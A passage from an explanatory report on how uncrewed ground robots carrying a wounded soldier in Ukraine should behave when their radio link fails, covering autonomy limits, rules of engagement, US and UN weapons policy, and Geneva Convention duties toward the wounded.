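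On the 1.7-kilometre road, the robot probably stood still for about 20 seconds at a time. If it had been set to turn back after ten seconds without contact, it might have done so hundreds of times and never arrived. With a five-minute timer, it would have got through. During the July 2025 outage, a five-minute timer would only have delayed whatever the robot did next by five minutes. Twenty seconds after losing contact, the robot cannot tell which of these two situations it is in.

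Waiting also helps only if the cause is temporary. If the robot has lost contact by driving behind a hill, waiting there won't remove the obstruction.

### Going back

When terrain blocks the signal, it makes sense for the robot to return to the last place where the signal was good. To do this, it needs a record of its path. GPS can provide one when nobody is jamming it. Otherwise the software has to estimate distance from wheel rotation, which is unreliable when the wheels slip in mud, or match current camera images against those from the way out, which is hard in the dark and from the opposite direction.

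TechUkraine's *Lanka Robotics* describes a Ukrainian start-up that was testing a module of this kind in late 2025. By the company's account, the module used cameras to drive a robot 100 metres without a link or GPS, either onward along its course or back to the last point of stable connection. The company had tested it on a training ground and was handing it over to military units for trials. It still planned to add obstacle avoidance and the ability to retrace a whole route.

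Retracing can fail if the road has changed since the robot passed. It also fails if the whole network is down, because there is no signal to return to. Places with good reception also tend to be open to the sky, where drones can easily see the robot, so backing out of the trees to reconnect may expose a casualty on board.

When a robot carrying cargo loses contact, the unit usually wants it to go back to a place where somebody can steer it. When it is carrying a casualty, whether it should go back depends on which way it was heading. If it was on the way to surgery, going back takes the casualty closer to the front. In the running case, backing up a short distance might restore the link and let an operator take over. If the link did not return and the robot kept going back, it would end up at the first position, which is option (D).

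### Carrying on, or making for a safe point

The robot can continue to the next waypoint, a stored point on its route, instead of going back. To do this, it needs to estimate its own position and detect obstacles. A position error of a few metres may put the robot in a ditch or on a mine, and without obstacle detection, a new crater or fallen tree can end the trip.

Continuing through short gaps in contact could help a casualty a great deal. At 13 kilometres an hour, Lanka's 100 metres takes about 28 seconds to drive. This would not have made much difference in the July 2025 outage, but on the 1.7-kilometre road it might have kept the robot moving through the interruptions and cut the trip to minutes. A vehicle travelling at 78 kilometres an hour covers 100 metres in less than five seconds, so it would need to drive much farther on its own to get the same benefit.

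When contact is lost for longer, the main problem is that the waypoints may be out of date. For cargo they are usually still right, because someone chose them to deliver it. But the plan may not include a casualty who came aboard halfway. In the running case, unless the soldiers at the first position could change the route, the next waypoint is on the way to the second position, so continuing amounts to option (E).

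A preset safe point avoids this by giving the vehicle a separate destination for when it loses contact. The vehicle needs a route there from wherever the link fails, which takes a better map than following a single line of waypoints. Somebody also has to choose the point, and it has to remain safe. Russian soldiers may have moved into it since it was chosen, or drones may be watching the approach.

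Whether a place is safe also depends on the load. A robot carrying ammunition can wait in a hollow under trees, where a recovery robot can find it. The hollow would also hide a casualty from drones, but a casualty needs a safe point with people who can help, ideally the surgical team's location.

Arriving there without contact is also risky. Conference slides from 2018 by NDIA, a US defence industry association, list "unsafe UxS returns to base" (UxS means uncrewed systems) among typical safety concerns, along with loss of communications. The Modern War Institute notes that some robots in this war drive explosives into enemy positions. Medics who see an unannounced robot approaching in the dark with ammunition on board may reasonably take it for an attack and shoot.

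### What off-road autonomy can do in 2026

Every behaviour except stopping and waiting requires the robot to drive off-road without an operator, and the evidence on how well robots can do this is mixed.

The most careful account is *Development of off-road autonomy for unmanned ground vehicles* (Thoresen, Baksaas and colleagues, 2026), from FFI, Norway's defence research institute. The team fitted a tracked military robot with software for perceiving the ground, planning a path and following it. The robot had to find its way using onboard sensors and a local map, without a preset path or precise satellite positioning. The team tested it on benchmark routes ranging from open fields and dirt roads to narrow trails and forest, and in long-range trials.

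The robot managed open terrain and wide vehicle trails but struggled in dense vegetation and narrow passages, partly because its software could not classify terrain by type. Tall grass and a rock of the same height can produce similar readings from a sensor that measures only shape, but a vehicle can drive through only the grass. Thoresen and colleagues also found that randomness influenced the robot's decisions, which made its behavior hard to predict. They concluded that the system was not yet ready for operational use.

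In the running case, the covered route (A) protects the casualty because it runs through trees and along narrow tracks, where the Norwegian robot did worst. The open road (B) is easier to drive, so a vehicle with similar software, set to prefer the route it is most likely to complete, would tend to take the casualty into the open.

Ukrainian soldiers have got much further by preparing the route. Mukhina (2026), in *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map*, reports that in November a robot covered almost 20 kilometres with nobody steering, after its crew had scanned the route in 3D. If such a system worked without a link, it could plausibly reach the surgical team in the running case. But the crew watched for mines and Russian drones during the drive, so people were still supervising it. A scan also goes out of date, and if the plan was only to deliver ammunition, the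 crew may not have scanned the route to the surgeons.

Defence Blog's *Ukraine runs largest ground drone trial yet* reports that more than 70 robots from 50 manufacturers attempted an unfamiliar 10-kilometre course while jammers varied their frequencies, and most finished. This is encouraging, but a robot whose link held could have finished without ever driving itself.

Twenty military teams still steered their robots by remote control at a contest near Lviv that included simulated evacuations, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine’s Ground Robots Compete in Challenges Designed to Save Soldiers’ Lives* (4 December 2026). Cost is part of the reason. RAND notes that self-driving needs a lot of computing power, which makes the robot more expensive if the computer is on board and dependent on the link if it is elsewhere. Lanka's co-founder puts the price of foreign autonomy systems at $100,000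 to $200,000, ten to twenty times that of a typical Ukrainian robot.

In *AI-Enabled Autonomous Casualty Evacuation in Large-Scale Combat Operations*, a presentation at a US military health research meeting, Goldshmidt (2026) argues that future breakthroughs in robotic evacuation will come mainly from autonomy rather than better mechanics. That seems right for the drive, although the MAUL's armoured capsule has already made a real difference to at least one casualty.

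### What the vehicle cannot find out

Driving without a link and judging whether to change the plan are separate abilities. A robot that can follow a scanned route for 20 kilometres may have no way to represent that its load now includes a person. Better driving makes the question of priorities more pressing, because a robot that drives well without a link can take a casualty all the way to the wrong place, while one that can only stop leaves them where the link failed.

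Without the link, the vehicle lacks information it would need to decide whether the plan should change. It can't determine whether the order still stands, because the commander may have cancelled it a minute after contact ended. It also can't determine whether the receiving point is safe. Cameras might show a crater in the road ahead, but they won't show that the surgical team moved an hour ago or that drones have started to circle the receiving point's entrance.

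The robot also can't be sure why contact ended. Jamming may have cut the link, or the operator may be dead. The operator's death is a realistic possibility, since CEPA's team works with drones constantly overhead and hides its van under trees. Waiting may restore contact if the cause is jamming, but if the operator has died, it helps only if someone else can take over the controls, and the robot can't detect whether anyone is trying to.

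The robot can reduce some of this uncertainty. If its receiver picks up strong noise on the usual frequency, it is probably being jammed. If the satellite connection works but no commands arrive, the trouble is more likely at the operator's end. If the signal returns after the robot backs up 50 metres, terrain was probably to blame. A designer could include these simple checks without any advanced autonomy, but they only provide information about the link, not about the order or the surgical team.

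Melon Robotics concludes that since the vehicle cannot know which cause applies, its behaviour "must be safe in all of them". An underwater robot can often come close to this by floating to the surface, but a ground robot with a casualty aboard has no equivalent option. Waiting is reasonable if the jamming is about to stop, but may be fatal if the operator is dead. Driving to the surgeons is right if they are still there, but could be disastrous if they have gone.

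The vehicle can at least measure how long it has been out of contact. The last order and the last report from the surgical team are almost certainly still current thirty seconds after the link fails, but either may be out of date after three hours, and the casualty will have had no care in that time.

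## What do rules of engagement settle, and what do they leave open?

The last order in the vehicle's memory is one of several documents that apply to its trip. Another is the rules of engagement, which debates about military robots often focus on. These rules concern the use of force, so they matter a great deal if the vehicle carries a gun but settle very little if it is unarmed and has a casualty aboard. In that case, most of the guidance on what the vehicle should do has to come from other orders.

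### How states write the rules

States usually classify their rules of engagement for real operations, so outsiders can't check which rules a particular brigade operates under. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) offers a public substitute, a menu of model rules that any country can adapt. The *Newport Rules of Engagement Handbook* serves the same purpose.

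The Sanremo menu covers actions from individual self-defence to the destruction of satellites. Each rule permits or prohibits one kind of action, with blanks for details such as an area or a type of target. Staff officers start from the mission and its tasks, choose rules, fill in the blanks and check that the force can still carry out the tasks. Every set must cover certain subjects, such as self-defence and carrying weapons, even if the chosen rule is a prohibition. A national authority, or the governing body of an organisation such as the UN, then approves the set.

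Rules of engagement cannot permit more than the law allows, and governments often make them stricter for political reasons. In a worked example, a naval commander enforcing sanctions asks for two new rules. The superior headquarters permits force against anyone who uses force to interfere with the mission, but refuses permission to enter a neighbouring state's waters because the UN Secretary-General has diplomatic action pending.

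Commanders lower down can restrict the rules further but can't exceed them. A senior commander can also retain a rule, which means nobody may use it without that commander's specific approval. A vehicle that has lost contact can't use a retained rule unless the commander gave this approval in advance.

Cole and colleagues state that operation orders, not rules of engagement, assign missions and give tactical instructions. Their menu of rules has no series on radio silence or on moving the wounded. The closest is a line on the back of a sample soldier's card that tells troops to collect and care for all the wounded. The line gives no guidance on how much of the mission they should give up to do so.

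Under the Sanremo method, if the rules do not address a measure, commanders must assume that they have no authority for it beyond self-defence. This assumption applies to the kinds of action that rules of engagement regulate, and driving a casualty to a surgeon is not normally one of them. A programmer might mistakenly translate the assumption as "do nothing that the rules don't expressly permit", and the vehicle would then fail to turn toward the surgeons, because no rule of engagement permits it to.

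### Which document governs each option

A NATO-style operation order usually has five paragraphs: situation, mission, execution, sustainment, and command and signal. The dawn delivery belongs under mission and execution. Evacuation arrangements come under sustainment, often as a reference to the unit's standing medical procedures. Radio restrictions come under command and signal. Routes may be in the order or in a separate movement order. The rules of engagement are typically in an annex.

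| Option | Main documents | What rules of engagement might add |
|---|---|---|
| (A) Covered route to the surgical team | Movement order for the route, medical procedures for the destination | A closed area across the route |
| (B) Open road to the surgical team | Movement order for the route, medical procedures for the destination | A closed area across the route |
| (C) Wait under cover | Lost-link setting, signals instructions | Nothing, unless the vehicle is armed |
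| (D) Return to the casualty's unit | Lost-link setting, medical procedures | Nothing, unless the vehicle is armed |
| (E) Finish the delivery, then evacuate | Mission order | Nothing, unless the vehicle is armed |

A movement order might settle the choice between (A) and (B) by keeping vehicles off the open road. The choice between (E) and the surgical team is harder, because the mission order supports one and the medical procedures support the other. Both documents may be clear without specifying which takes priority. The commander responsible for both would normally decide, so even well-drafted rules of engagement would not settle the choice.

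The closed areas in the table come from a series of model rules on where forces may go. Drafters can ban entry outright or allow exceptions, and the handbook lists distress as one example of an exception. If the covered route crossed a closed area, the vehicle might have to take the open road unless the rules included an exception for casualties. This situation is probably uncommon, since the series mainly concerns other states' territory, waters and airspace.

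Another model rule prohibits active sensors, which send out a signal and measure what comes back. The wording covers the laser scanners that some ground robots use to navigate, though its drafters may have been thinking of radar that gives away a ship's position. A vehicle that depends on such a scanner would have to stop to obey the rule, so the rule would determine what happened to the casualty even though it isn't about routes or evacuation.

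### Can an armed vehicle fire to protect the casualty?

Suppose the vehicle in the running case also has a machine gun, and a drone approaches after the link fails. (Arming a vehicle that carries the wounded may affect its legal protection.) In a war, soldiers seldom need self-defence to justify shooting at an enemy drone. One rule in the Sanremo menu permits attacks on declared hostile forces and other military objectives, whether or not they threaten anyone at that moment. Self-defence matters more where the rules are narrower, as in peacekeeping.

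The model rules largely settle whether self-defence covers a machine. Cole and colleagues treat self-defence as a right of individuals, units and nations. Opinio Juris' *Unit Self-Defence* (2014) defines the unit version as a right of unit commanders, which some militaries also treat as an obligation. A robot is neither a person nor a commander, so it has no such right. Defending a robot with no one on board is defence of property, for which states may permit deadly force or forbid force altogether.

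Loading a casualty onto a robot changes the grounds for using force to defend it. One model rule permits deadly force in defence of property if destroying the property is likely to create an imminent threat to someone's life, and a note classes this as self-defence or the protection of others. A soldier who shoots at a drone diving on the loaded vehicle is therefore defending the casualty, even if this also protects the robot.

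This reasoning is hard to extend to the ammunition because the threat must be "imminent". Soldiers at the second position may die without the load, but if they have enough ammunition for two days, losing it does not threaten them imminently. The argument is much stronger if the enemy is overrunning them now, but a vehicle without a link has no way to receive that information.

National law also matters. An essay published by the Royal Australian Navy compares a corporal and a frigate's commanding officer, each facing a second attack after the first has missed. The corporal may fire regardless of the rules of engagement if there is an imminent threat to life, but the captain's position is very different. Some states let commanders restrict even individual self-defence. If an alliance shared evacuation robots, one member might accept a gun setting that another would not.

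None of this means that a soldier's right of self-defence passes to software. Self-defence requires an attack or a reasonable belief that one is imminent, and force is allowed only if the alternatives are exhausted, unavailable or insufficient. Cole and colleagues list possible signs of hostile intent, such as aiming a weapon or moving close enough to use it, but add that no checklist is conclusive. Ukrainian crews often send a small drone ahead of an evacuation robot, and that drone may come as close to the robot as a hostile one would. Medics approaching in the dark to unload the casualty may look much like an assault team on a thermal camera, and a gun that fired at anything nearby could kill them.

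A conscious casualty could make the decision, and some in Ukraine have had to shoot at drones from the robot. Because the casualty in the running case can't, only the limits that people set earlier remain. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* describes how commanders can restrict a weapon to a certain area, kind of target or period. It gives operators the tasks of guiding, observing and terminating, all of which require a link.

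Letting the gun fire unattended is easiest to justify if it can fire only at drones. If it wrongly shoots one down, the unit has usually lost only equipment, but if it fails to shoot, the casualty may die. Stray rounds could still hit someone, and the muzzle flash might attract more drones, so even this limited permission could leave the casualty worse off.

### US policy on weapons that lose contact

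The main US policy in this area is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09. The 2012 version it replaced had an explicit rule that, when communications were degraded or lost, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform could not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected.

The 2023 text has no such clause. It mentions the problem in its definition of failure, which includes "communications degradation" and "jamming" among the possible causes. Human Rights Watch (2023) traces this list to the 2012 version. The 2023 text also requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with commanders' and operators' intentions. A weapon that can't do this must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement", and only termination is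 possible when the link is down.

The definitions preserve much of the old rule. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. If the gun on the evacuation vehicle is meant to choose its own targets after losing contact, it is an autonomous weapon. Three senior Pentagon officials must approve it before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exception applies or the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives the review for urgent military need.

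The directive does not ban a gun that keeps shooting at drones after the link fails, but such a gun would probably need the senior review, which makes approval considerably harder to get. One exception covers operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles against materiel targets (equipment, not people), and a drone would presumably count as materiel. But "operator-supervised" means that operators can intervene and stop an engagement, which nobody can do without a link. Another exception covers platforms with personnel on board, which might include the casualty, but it also requires supervision.

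The directive governs weapons that select and engage targets. It excludes "unarmed platforms", including autonomous ones, so it does not apply to the unarmed vehicle in the running case. Even for an armed vehicle, the directive's policy on minimising failures is about reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting mission objectives. It does not cover where the vehicle takes its casualty.

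The 2023 version still appears to be current. Amid disagreement over what counts as an autonomous weapon, Tan (2026) argued in July for updating its definitions, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. No reissue seems to have followed. Congress may add its own requirements, since a Senate panel has approved rules on autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

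### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

International rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to begin drafting rules for autonomous weapons. But the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (Jurist, 2026) attributes this to opposition from the United States and Russia.

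During the conference, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026). An unarmed evacuation robot uses no force, so it falls outside the main subject of the talks. A future requirement for a person to approve every attack would prevent the gun from firing after contact ended, but it would leave all five options in the running case open. Armies probably won't get guidance from the Geneva talks on how an evacuation robot should treat its casualty.

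### Can the vehicle break radio silence to call for help?

Whether the vehicle may send a message depends on the signals instructions and any exceptions in them. Self-defence doesn't settle the question, because sending a message is not a use of force. In a note to their rules on warnings, Cole and colleagues say that nothing in those rules stops a vehicle from communicating, but this does not override a ban in another order.

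It is hard to keep strict radio silence while controlling a vehicle by radio, because the vehicle has to send video back the whole way. In the running case, it was presumably transmitting until the link failed. If its operators were allowed to use that link, a short call on the same frequency may reveal little that the enemy could not already have detected. But repeated calls from one spot could help the enemy find a vehicle that has stopped to hide, and calls made from beside the surgical team could also give away the team.

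If jamming has cut the link, a call may fail to get through and still reveal where the vehicle is. Listening for a new order is much less risky because it doesn't require transmitting. A sensible exception to radio silence might therefore allow the vehicle to send one short message when a casualty is aboard, from a place it is about to leave. Somebody with authority over the signals instructions would have to approve this exception before the trip.

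### Why "just follow orders" is not enough

When a robot follows orders, other units can plan around it, medics know when to expect it, and it is easier to work out afterwards who was responsible. A robot that improvised might arrive unannounced and draw fire from its own side. But following orders works only if a current order covers the situation.

The mission order in the running case does not mention the casualty, and treating that omission as an instruction to carry on would attribute to the commander a decision they may never have made.

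Orders also go out of date. The Sanremo system deals with this by listing every rule still in force in each new message, so a commander only needs to keep the latest one. This works well for anyone who receives that message, but a vehicle without a link may have an older one that looks just as complete.

Even a current message can contradict itself. In the handbook's naval example, the opening paragraph of the reply gives the newly authorised rule as 20C, but the list below gives it as 20D. Rule 20C permits force to accomplish the mission, and 20D permits force against those who use force to interfere with it. A human reader would see from the rest of the message that 20D was meant, since 20C was already in force. Software that read only the first paragraph would get it wrong. Cole and colleagues require commanders who find the rules unclear to seek clarification immediately, but a vehicle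 that has lost contact cannot do so.

Armies don't expect complete obedience from people either. Under the Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, a manifestly unlawful order doesn't excuse a soldier who commits a war crime. If a headquarters ordered a driver to dump a wounded prisoner by the roadside to make room for ammunition, the driver should refuse. A robot would carry out the same command unless someone had programmed it not to, and the people who gave the command would still be responsible.

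However, the duty to refuse helps little in the running case. Delivering ammunition to one's own soldiers is ordinary military work, and an order to finish the delivery first might be bad without being manifestly unlawful. A human driver who turned toward the surgeons would more likely justify it by saying the commander would have wanted it than by citing this duty.

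## What does the law of war require for a wounded person on a robot?

The duty to refuse criminal orders applies only in extreme cases, but armies also have everyday legal duties toward the wounded. The main ones come from the First Geneva Convention of 1949 and Additional Protocol I of 1977, which extends it. Russia and Ukraine have joined both treaties, but the United States never ratified the Protocol. Gillard (2026), in *Addressing the crisis of medical care in armed conflict*, a legal study for the British think tank Chatham House, explains that an army owes the same duties to its own wounded as it owes to the enemy's. These duties therefore cover the casualty in the running case, whichever side that person fought on.

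### Respect, protect, collect and care

Under Article 12 of the Convention, armies must respect and protect the wounded in all circumstances, and must care for those in their power. Respecting the wounded means not attacking, killing or mistreating them. Protecting them means taking steps to keep them from harm. Retter (2024), in *Should military robots designed to evacuate injured soldiers from the battlefield carry small arms*, draws on the 2016 commentary by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) to list the harms covered, including violence by others, the dangers of combat and those of the person's own medical condition. The drones and the wound therefore both count in the choice between the covered route (A) and the open road (B), and the list does not rank one above the other.

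To qualify for this protection, a person must need medical help and refrain from hostile acts. An unconscious casualty meets both conditions. It is less certain whether wounded soldiers who shoot at drones from the robot do. According to Gillard, wounded combatants who keep fighting lose their protection from attack, but shooting at a drone that is about to kill them may not be the same as rejoining the battle.

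Article 15 also requires "all possible measures" to search for and collect the wounded "without delay". According to Gillard, this includes moving them to a safer place where someone can treat them. Returning to the casualty's unit (D) fits that duty poorly because it takes the casualty back toward the fighting, but it might be defensible if nobody else is within reach.

Words like "possible" allow for military circumstances. Article 10 of the Protocol requires care "to the fullest extent practicable" and with the least possible delay. Gillard calls this an obligation of means, not of result, so an army doesn't break the law merely because a casualty dies on the way. In 2003, for example, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission declined to hold Eritrea liable for failing to give Ethiopian prisoners medical care at the front and during evacuation, citing the harsh conditions and the limited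 training and equipment of front-line troops. But Gillard says an army may not actively withhold care.

### Does any rule put the casualty above the mission?

No article of either treaty ranks a casualty against a delivery. The best text in favor of putting the mission first is a Canadian military handbook, the Government of Canada's *Chapter 7*. It requires Canadian troops to take all feasible measures to collect the wounded after combat, but not to endanger their own lives or "the success of the mission". If the mission can justify leaving a wounded person in a field, it can presumably justify making them wait on a robot while the robot finishes delivering ammunition, since the soldiers waiting for the ammunition may also die without it.

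However, the Canadian exception concerns recovering the wounded, and in the running case the soldiers at the first position have already recovered the casualty, who still has to be taken to care. The handbook requires care "to the extent possible" but makes no exception to that duty for the mission. It is also one country's guidance, which cannot change what the treaties require of everyone else.

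The argument for putting the casualty first rests on the wording of Article 12, which forbids armies to wilfully leave the wounded without medical assistance. An army that has to abandon its wounded to the enemy must leave medical staff and supplies with them only "as far as military considerations permit". The duty of care in the same article has no such qualification, which suggests the drafters omitted it deliberately. On this reading, a vehicle that could go straight to a surgical team but drives the casualty to another front-line position first is withholding available care.

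This argument has merit, but it goes too far if it means that no military reason can ever delay an evacuation. Armies routinely keep vehicles and fuel for other tasks while wounded soldiers wait, and few people would call every such decision a violation. It is also hard to judge what is "practicable" in a war without considering the military situation.

The more defensible view is that the law allows a delay for a serious military reason but not for a trivial one. A commander who knew the second position was under attack and about to run out of ammunition might lawfully choose to finish the delivery (E), at least if the detour was short. A commander who knew the position had enough ammunition for two days would have difficulty explaining why going straight to the surgeons was not practicable.

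In the running case, perhaps nobody made that judgement. An army might argue that the vehicle had no other instructions and that nothing more was possible once the link failed. But a duty to take all possible measures plausibly includes measures before the trip, such as storing a route to the surgical team or giving the soldiers who load a casualty a way to select it. If these measures were cheap and easy, pointing to their absence is a weak excuse. This is an inference from the treaty wording, and it is uncertain how a court would apply that wording to a robot's settings.

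The law is much firmer against treating casualties differently because of which side they are on. Only urgent medical reasons can justify priority in treatment, and Gillard describes the ban on other distinctions as absolute, unlike the duty to provide care. Suppose an army set a vehicle to go to the surgeons with a wounded Ukrainian aboard but to finish its delivery with a wounded Russian aboard. That difference would very likely be unlawful, even if the army could have justified either route on its own.

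### When does a robot count as a medical transport?

The rules on attacking the vehicle are separate from the rules on attacking the person on it. Article 35 of the Convention and Article 21 of the Protocol protect medical transports on land. Under Article 8 of the Protocol, a medical transport must be "assigned exclusively to medical transportation" and be under the control of a competent authority on one side of the war, so a vehicle does not qualify just because it is carrying a patient. Breitegger (2014), in *The legal framework applicable to insecurity and violence affecting the delivery of health care*, notes that even a private car taking the wounded to hospital falls outside this definition.

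To be protected as a medical transport, a robot must be assigned "exclusively" to that work, but the assignment may be temporary, and the Protocol sets no minimum period. According to Gillard, while the assignment lasts, the vehicle may contain only the wounded, medical staff, and medical equipment or supplies, and may have no other use. A robot could therefore take ammunition forward as an ordinary military vehicle and bring a casualty back as a protected medical transport, provided that someone with authority assigned it to medical work for the return trip.

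In practice, it may be unclear who has that authority. Gillard found no examples of how authorities supervised medical transports during armed conflicts. At a front-line position at night, the only workable method might be a standing order that assigns any robot carrying only casualties to medical transport until medics unload it.

Gillard also says that the authority must keep control throughout the vehicle's operation. Losing the radio link probably doesn't end that control, because control here seems to mean responsibility for how the vehicle is used. An ambulance is still a medical vehicle when its radio breaks, but it has a driver who can keep it to medical work, whereas a robot can only follow its settings. An army would have a stronger claim to control if those settings kept the robot on medical work until it reached the medics than if they might send it back to a supply depot with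 the casualty aboard.

The status of the vehicle in the running case depends on its load and assignment:

| Stage | Vehicle | Casualty | Emblem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ammunition only | Lawful target | Not yet aboard | Not allowed |
| Ammunition and casualty | Lawful target | Protected from deliberate attack | Not allowed |
| Casualty only, no medical assignment | Probably still a lawful target, as an army supply vehicle | Protected from deliberate attack | Not allowed |
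| Casualty only, exclusive medical assignment | Protected medical transport | Protected from deliberate attack | Allowed if authorised |

The casualty keeps the same personal protection throughout, but the remaining crates prevent the vehicle from becoming a medical transport. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* notes an exception for small arms and ammunition taken from the wounded and not yet handed in. The casualty's own rifle and magazines would therefore not prevent the vehicle from qualifying, but ammunition meant for the second position would.

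Finishing the delivery (E) could therefore improve the vehicle's legal status for the final drive to the surgeons, if an assignment were in place. This is a poor reason to choose E, because the casualty would first have to travel farther beside the ammunition. The soldiers at the first position could have avoided the problem by unloading all the crates before loading their comrade, much as the Ukrainian units described earlier emptied their robots first. But the second position would then have gone without its delivery.

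Ignatieff's *Medical Transports* describes a similar problem with a helicopter in Sierra Leone's civil war. In 1997, the Russian-built Mi-17 made up to 15 flights a day above Freetown under continuous fire. It had no red cross, and it carried troops, ammunition, fuel and food on some flights and medics or casualties on others. Ignatieff concludes that the presence of wounded people did not by itself make it unlawful to shoot at the helicopter, since soldiers on the ground could not tell the flights apart. The comparison is imperfect because the rules for medical aircraft are stricter than those for ground vehicles and can require a flight plan. But robots present the same difficulty, since one carrying ammunition to a position looks much the same from above as one that has just delivered it.

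### How a medical transport loses protection

A genuine medical transport loses its special protection if its users commit "acts harmful to the enemy" outside its humanitarian work. Gillard's examples include moving ammunition, carrying able-bodied soldiers and gathering military information. A robot's operators need video to steer, but if they pass footage of Russian positions to their artillery, they are using a medical vehicle for reconnaissance.

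A robot's weapons can also affect whether it counts as a medical transport. Medical staff may carry light individual weapons to defend themselves and their patients, and Retter argues that evacuation robots should have small arms for the same purpose. However, the ICRC notes in its online casebook that such weapons are only for defence against unlawful attacks. A mounted machine gun hardly counts as a light individual weapon, so the armed vehicle discussed under rules of engagement would probably not qualify as a medical transport, even if it carried no cargo. Few armies are likely to want a robot that can fire on its own side, but Retter accepts that an armed robot would have to be able to do so, because medical staff may have to protect their patients from anyone.

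Before a medical vehicle loses its special protection, the other side must give a warning and, where appropriate, a reasonable time to stop the harmful use. Gillard says that a vehicle carrying both weapons and the wounded should be allowed to finish its journey if it poses no immediate threat. This would help the casualty in the running case a great deal, but it applies only to vehicles that already have medical status. The supply robot never had that status, so its opponents don't have to give such a warning.

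Even a warning about a true medical robot might achieve little after the link fails. The enemy could warn the robot's army, but the operators could not stop the vehicle, and its only passenger is unconscious. Gillard found it extremely difficult to identify any such warnings in recent conflicts, and found no reports of one before attacks on medical facilities in Ukraine.

A medical vehicle arguably regains its protection once the harmful use stops. But if a unit keeps moving weapons in its medical vehicles, the enemy will probably stop trusting the whole fleet. Robots that change roles every night could cause the same distrust, even if each change is lawful.

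### What an attacker must consider

If a Russian drone pilot sees the robot carrying both ammunition and a casualty, the pilot may lawfully attack it to destroy the ammunition, but not to kill the casualty. The two attacks might look identical on video, which makes it hard to prove that the pilot intended to kill the casualty.

An attacker aiming at the ammunition must still take feasible precautions to reduce harm to the casualty, and both Gillard and the ICRC treat this as settled. Lawyers disagree about whether the casualty's death also counts under the proportionality rule, which forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The Protocol refers to harm to civilians, and the casualty in the running case is a soldier. The ICRC's casebook counts harm to the wounded, but marks this as its authors' own view.

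If they are right, the attacker has to weigh the casualty's life against the military advantage of destroying the load. That advantage is small for a few crates bound for a well-supplied position, but may be large if the loss cuts off a position under assault. If they are wrong, only the ban on deliberate attack and the duty to take precautions protect the casualty.

Those precautions may offer little protection near the front. Gillard suggests searching a suspect vehicle and removing its weapons instead of destroying it, but a drone pilot several kilometres away can't do that. The pilot might follow the robot and attack it after someone has lifted the casualty off, although medics could then be standing beside it. Trying to disable only the wheels is risky when the casualty is strapped next to ammunition that might explode. A pilot who notices the casualty in the last second may have no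 time to act.

The pilot also has to know that somebody is aboard. An armoured capsule like the MAUL's stops fragments but hides the casualty, so the pilot can't see a reason to hold fire. Most crews would probably still prefer the armour, given the reports of deliberate attacks on evacuations.

The robot's own army also has a duty to protect the wounded from combat. Putting a casualty beside ammunition, which is a lawful target, is hard to justify if there is time to unload the ammunition or another vehicle is available. If neither is possible, carrying both may be the best practicable way to get the casualty out. Loading a casualty in the hope of shielding the ammunition would clearly breach the duty.

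### Would an emblem help?

Medical transports may display a red cross, red crescent or red crystal. The emblem makes them easier to recognise, but the law protects them even without it. Only authorised vehicles with special protection may use the emblem, so the robot in the running case can't lawfully display it while the ammunition is aboard. A unit that used the same robot for both medical transport and resupply would have to cover or remove the emblem before every supply run.

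A painted cross may also be of little use against modern weapons. Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues (2024), in *A next-generation protective emblem*, point out that the cross is visible only in ordinary light, while many weapons find their targets with thermal cameras or radar. They show two nearly identical British armoured vehicles, one for engineers and one for medics, distinguished only by small emblems. The SMArt 155, an artillery munition, searches an area about 150 metres in radius and identifies targets by shape, material and temperature. It attacks when two of the three match, without human confirmation. An ambulance built on a military vehicle could easily match all three.

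Hinck and colleagues propose an emblem that works across several frequencies, combining passive markings with active signals that a weapon's sensors can detect. Software would recognise it using machine learning, and encryption and authentication would make it harder to fake. The idea builds on a 1996 amendment to the Protocol's annex, which covers light, radio and electronic identification signals. The ICRC is separately studying a digital emblem for the computer systems of medical facilities.

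An electronic emblem would suit a robot that changes roles, because its operators could switch it off before loading ammunition. Being able to switch it on and off would also make misuse easy, and authentication could confirm who issued the emblem but not what the robot was carrying. The signal would also reveal the robot's position to anyone listening, including people who intend to attack it.

Ukrainian units may gain little from either kind. Small drones often drop grenades that have no sensors of their own, and a person usually watches the target through the drone's camera. Hinck and colleagues argue for a new emblem partly because an operator-controlled drone dropped grenades on an apparently injured soldier in this war. Better recognition might not have helped there, since the operator may already have seen that the soldier was hurt.

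There is also evidence of attacks on hospitals, which are easier to recognise than a small robot. Gillard cites a UN report that two Ukrainian hospitals were struck in March 2025 by loitering munitions, which circle an area before diving on a target. One was hit twice within two weeks, and the pattern suggested that the attacks may have been deliberate. In Afghanistan, Danish forces advised their medics not to display the emblem after the Taliban had attacked medical vehicles and staff. None of this evidence shows what happens to marked robots in Ukraine, and a visible emblem could help prove later that an attacker knew what the vehicle was. But crews trying to get through the kill zone unseen have good reason to prefer camouflage.

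### Do robots enlarge the duty to rescue enemy wounded?

The duty to collect the wounded covers enemy soldiers, but armies often leave them behind because retrieving them is dangerous. *An Ethical Consideration of Medical Drones in Wartime* (Rego, 2026) argues that robots weaken this excuse. A commander might reasonably refuse to risk four medics for one wounded enemy, but if a robot can go instead, the commander risks about $35,000 of equipment and some operational security. Rego also argues that the drafters of the Geneva Conventions most likely knew rescue would be expensive and did not treat the expense as an exception.

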